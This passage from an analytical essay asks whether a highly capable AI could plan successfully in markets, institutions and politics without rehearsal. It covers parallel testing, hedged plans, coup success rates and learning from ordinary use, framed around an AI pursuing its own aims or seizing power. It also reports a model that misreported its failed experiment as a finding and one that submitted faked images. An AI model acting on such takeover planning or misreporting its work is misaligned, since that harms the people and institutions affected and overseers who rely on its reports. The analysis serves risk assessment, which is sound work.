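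Their other examples come from engineering. Space probes are expensive to replace, so engineers work hard to get them right before launch and fit them with instruments they can put to new uses from Earth. The Human Genome Project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept improving their methods.

Mercury's orbit stays the same whatever astronomers publish about it, and a genome does not change when people read it. A space probe may fly only once, but engineers can repeat ground tests of the same type of engine as often as they need to. These examples are good evidence that strong reasoners can need fewer experiments in science, but each method has to work differently on a market or a ministry, which can react to being studied.

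### The same methods on systems that react

Existing data is the most promising of these methods for a live system, because reading old records does not disturb anyone. Its limit is that records sometimes fit two explanations equally well. Suppose a licensing authority has approved only small local companies and refused only large foreign ones. A large local company wants to know whether the officials care about size or about location. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after reading the records are

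odds before × P(records | size matters) / P(records | location matters)

If both explanations make the records equally likely, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1 and the records don't change the odds. A better reasoner could start with better odds, or notice evidence everyone else had missed, such as a remark about local jobs in an old decision. But if the records contain nothing that distinguishes the two explanations, more thought will not distinguish them. Nobody has measured how much unnoticed evidence public records contain, and this is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

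Faster tests are harder to find for social systems than for physical ones. Clocks on a satellite can test relativity in less than a day, and the result bears on starlight because the same equations govern both. No such equations connect an opinion poll to a referendum six months later, when the campaigns may have changed people's minds. A company can get a quick informal opinion from an official, but that opinion does not bind the authority, and asking for it reveals the company's plan to the official.

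Parallel tests work best on targets that have little in common and don't warn one another. If *n* results have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated results. Suppose a company puts a proposal to 100 town councils to learn how councils in general will respond. If the correlation is 0.1, perhaps because the councils belong to the same parties and read the same newspapers, the 100 answers are worth about 9 unrelated ones, and no number of councils would be worth more than 10. Comparing two versions of the proposal would cancel out much of what the councils have in common, but only if they don't discuss which version they received.

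Running the tests at the same time gives some protection. If every council replies within a month and councils take three months to compare notes, no reply depends on any other. But by the time the company carries out its real plan, the councils will have compared notes.

Testing several changes together can require many more trials if the changes, or the places where they are tested, affect one another. Since the 1940s, statisticians have known how to test seven changes in only eight trials. Each trial includes a different selection of the changes, arranged so that every change is present in four trials and absent from the other four. The eight results are enough to calculate eight unknowns, the starting level and the effect of each change, provided that no change alters the effect of another. If pairs of changes can strengthen or weaken each other, there are 21 more unknowns, one for each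 pair. If the trials take place in eight towns that watch one another, there are another 56 possible influences, one from each town on each of the other seven.

Eight results cannot determine 85 unknowns, no matter how fast the computer is. An analyst can get an answer by assuming that most of these influences are negligible. Engineers often make that assumption safely because they can check it with a few extra trials, but extra trials in the eight towns would cause more interference.

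Large online platforms already provide better equipment for social experiments, but their owners get most of the benefit.

The last method is to make a plan that works under several hypotheses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. The engineers could do this because they knew both possibilities in advance and one satellite had room for both. In a social system, people can respond in ways that nobody has listed. A planner in Kenya could have prepared for badly trained teachers and late pay without foreseeing the union's campaign against fixed-term contracts. If a plan has five steps, and at each one there is a 90 percent chance that the planner has allowed for the actual response, the chance of meeting no unforeseen response is 59 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is 95 percent, so greater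 ability would help a great deal if it improved foresight that much.

Some hedges also exclude each other. A company can't both publish a proposal and keep it confidential. But a plan can survive a response that nobody predicted. Spare money, spare time and early steps that are easy to abandon all help against many kinds of surprise. Such early steps also make the planner less likely to fall into a trap. A patient AI with ample resources could have more of this protection than most people can.

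### Tasks that a computer can check

The argument so far assumes an AI that reasons extremely well about people and institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that the present kind of progress will produce such an AI quickly. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones.

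A mathematical proof is the clearest case of a verifiable task. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), this took a system of roughly 1,000 agents. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the proof is so long and technical that a team of mathematicians who began in 2024 had planned to spend five years formalizing part of it. The model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

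Proof checking meets all five conditions for easy repetition. A thousand agents can submit failed steps without affecting each other, the checker applies the same rules every time, and a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that this is harder to do when nobody can define success precisely. AI's rapid progress in mathematics therefore shows how much it can achieve when trial and error is easy, but is weaker evidence about what it could do with one attempt.

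Results on open-ended tasks have been poorer. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents research open-ended questions, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Newsroom America reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

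Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements the institute sets for its own staff, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI that misreads its experiments in this way learns less from each one and would need to run more of them.

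Newer models have not closed this gap. A follow-up paper, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the institute's standard. Models do meet it on particular tasks, though. Hong and colleagues had dropped one charting task from the earlier test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

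The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is indirect evidence about live systems, because a task can be open-ended without involving a system that reacts. A research paper, for example, is hard to grade but does not react to its author, while a market reacts to a trader whose results can be scored exactly every day. The gap is most relevant to the kind of judgment an AI would need to plan well with few trials.

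### The Remote Labor Index

AI has recently improved very quickly on one kind of open-ended work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the test contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. A typical project took a human professional 11.5 hours. People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work by comparing it with the professional's.

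The best score was 2.5 percent in October 2025, equivalent to 6 of the 240 projects. It reached 16.1 percent by July 2026 and 41.3 percent in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe takes the November figure from Anthropic's own comparisons and lists scores of about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41.3 percent by 6 points in either direction, but it could not explain a rise this large. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can double at most once more, to 83 percent.

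Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this improvement alone enough to show that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on open-ended work has stalled. Human judges decide the score, so the agents could not have succeeded just by satisfying an automatic checker.

The agents also complete the projects without showing a client any drafts. In the July round, a second AI played a demanding client, checking the work against the instructions and returning it for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the test, credited this arrangement with turning extra spending into better work. This supports the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that more thought can replace some experiments. Part of the rise by July therefore came from a better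 set-up and, for the top model, a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

However, an AI critic is an imperfect substitute for a client. 新智元 reports that when the center tried AI judges in place of human ones, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a three-dimensional model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. An AI that practised mainly against such judges would greatly overestimate its own skill.

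The test also leaves out most of what makes live systems difficult. The client's instructions come in a file and don't change, so researchers can give the same 240 projects to every new model. An agent does not have to find the client, negotiate the fee or deal with a rival who undercuts it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition also explicitly excludes interacting with other people.

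### Success without rehearsal

People can succeed at things they could not rehearse. Political scientists have counted more than 450 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. About half of new American businesses survive at least five years, although many of their founders had never started a company. An AI with the same odds would not need hundreds of live trials, and one that planned better than people might have better odds.

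These figures probably overstate a newcomer's chances. Officers who expect a coup to fail usually don't attempt one, and the count misses many plots that the authorities broke up early. Those who do try have often spent decades in the army and know the colleagues whose support they need. Founders tend to start companies in industries where they have worked. Both groups have years of practice with the people and institutions their plans depend on, even though they haven't rehearsed the whole plan.

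Some people who seized power had failed at first. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte attempted coups in France in 1836 and 1840, and went to prison after the second. French voters elected him president in 1848, and he took full power in another coup three years later. His early failures may have helped him by making him better known, but he needed 15 years and a revolution led by other people to succeed.

People can also learn during a single attempt. A founder who sees the first customers ignore a product can change it before the money runs out. An AI that thought much faster than the people around it could reconsider its whole plan after every reply. This may be its greatest advantage in a live system, because revising a plan partway through doesn't require resetting the system. Each revision still has to start from the situation the earlier steps created, so revising helps most when those steps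 do little damage.

### Learning from ordinary use

An AI that many people use could gain some of this experience without staging a trial. Suppose 20,000 people ask an assistant for help with license applications and later mention the result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so similar applicants get slightly different drafts, and whoever holds the records gets some of the benefits of a randomized experiment. If half the drafts happened to open with a summary, and about half of all the applications succeeded, the sample-size rule for A/B tests suggests that the records could reliably reveal a difference of 2 percentage points in approval rates.

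The people who report back may not be typical. If 1 percent of successful applicants return to the assistant, compared with 3 percent of those refused, a true approval rate of 50 percent will look like 25 percent, and a better draft's true rate of 60 percent will look like 33 percent. The records would greatly understate the applicants' chances, but the better draft would still show the higher rate, as long as the draft did not affect who came back.

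Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI cannot become superhuman at most tasks without this kind of experience. Programmers have made a vast amount of their work public, but for most other tasks the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples, and Reed argues that an isolated AI cannot simulate them because customers and voters reveal what they want only by acting.

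Reed wrote this in May 2026 and warned readers that the claims were "bombastic". Since then, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sharply in fields far from programming, and Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Both results suggest that skills carry over between tasks more than Reed expected. The evidence is inconclusive, because millions of people were using earlier models during those months and developers may also have bought examples of the work. If Reed is even partly right, an AI confined to a data center would be poorly prepared for live systems, and much worse prepared than one in wide use.

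However, a model normally handles each conversation separately, and it learns from the others only if the developer trains it on the records or gives it access to them. Reed notes that this depends on customers agreeing to share their data. The records may help the developer long before they help an AI pursuing its own aims.

Wide use also changes the system the AI is learning about. If thousands of applicants send letters drafted by the same assistant, officials will start to recognize the style, and results from the first few months may no longer apply. In extreme cases, the volume alone may lead them to close the channel. The records would also have the most data on common requests and little on anything as unusual as launching a currency.
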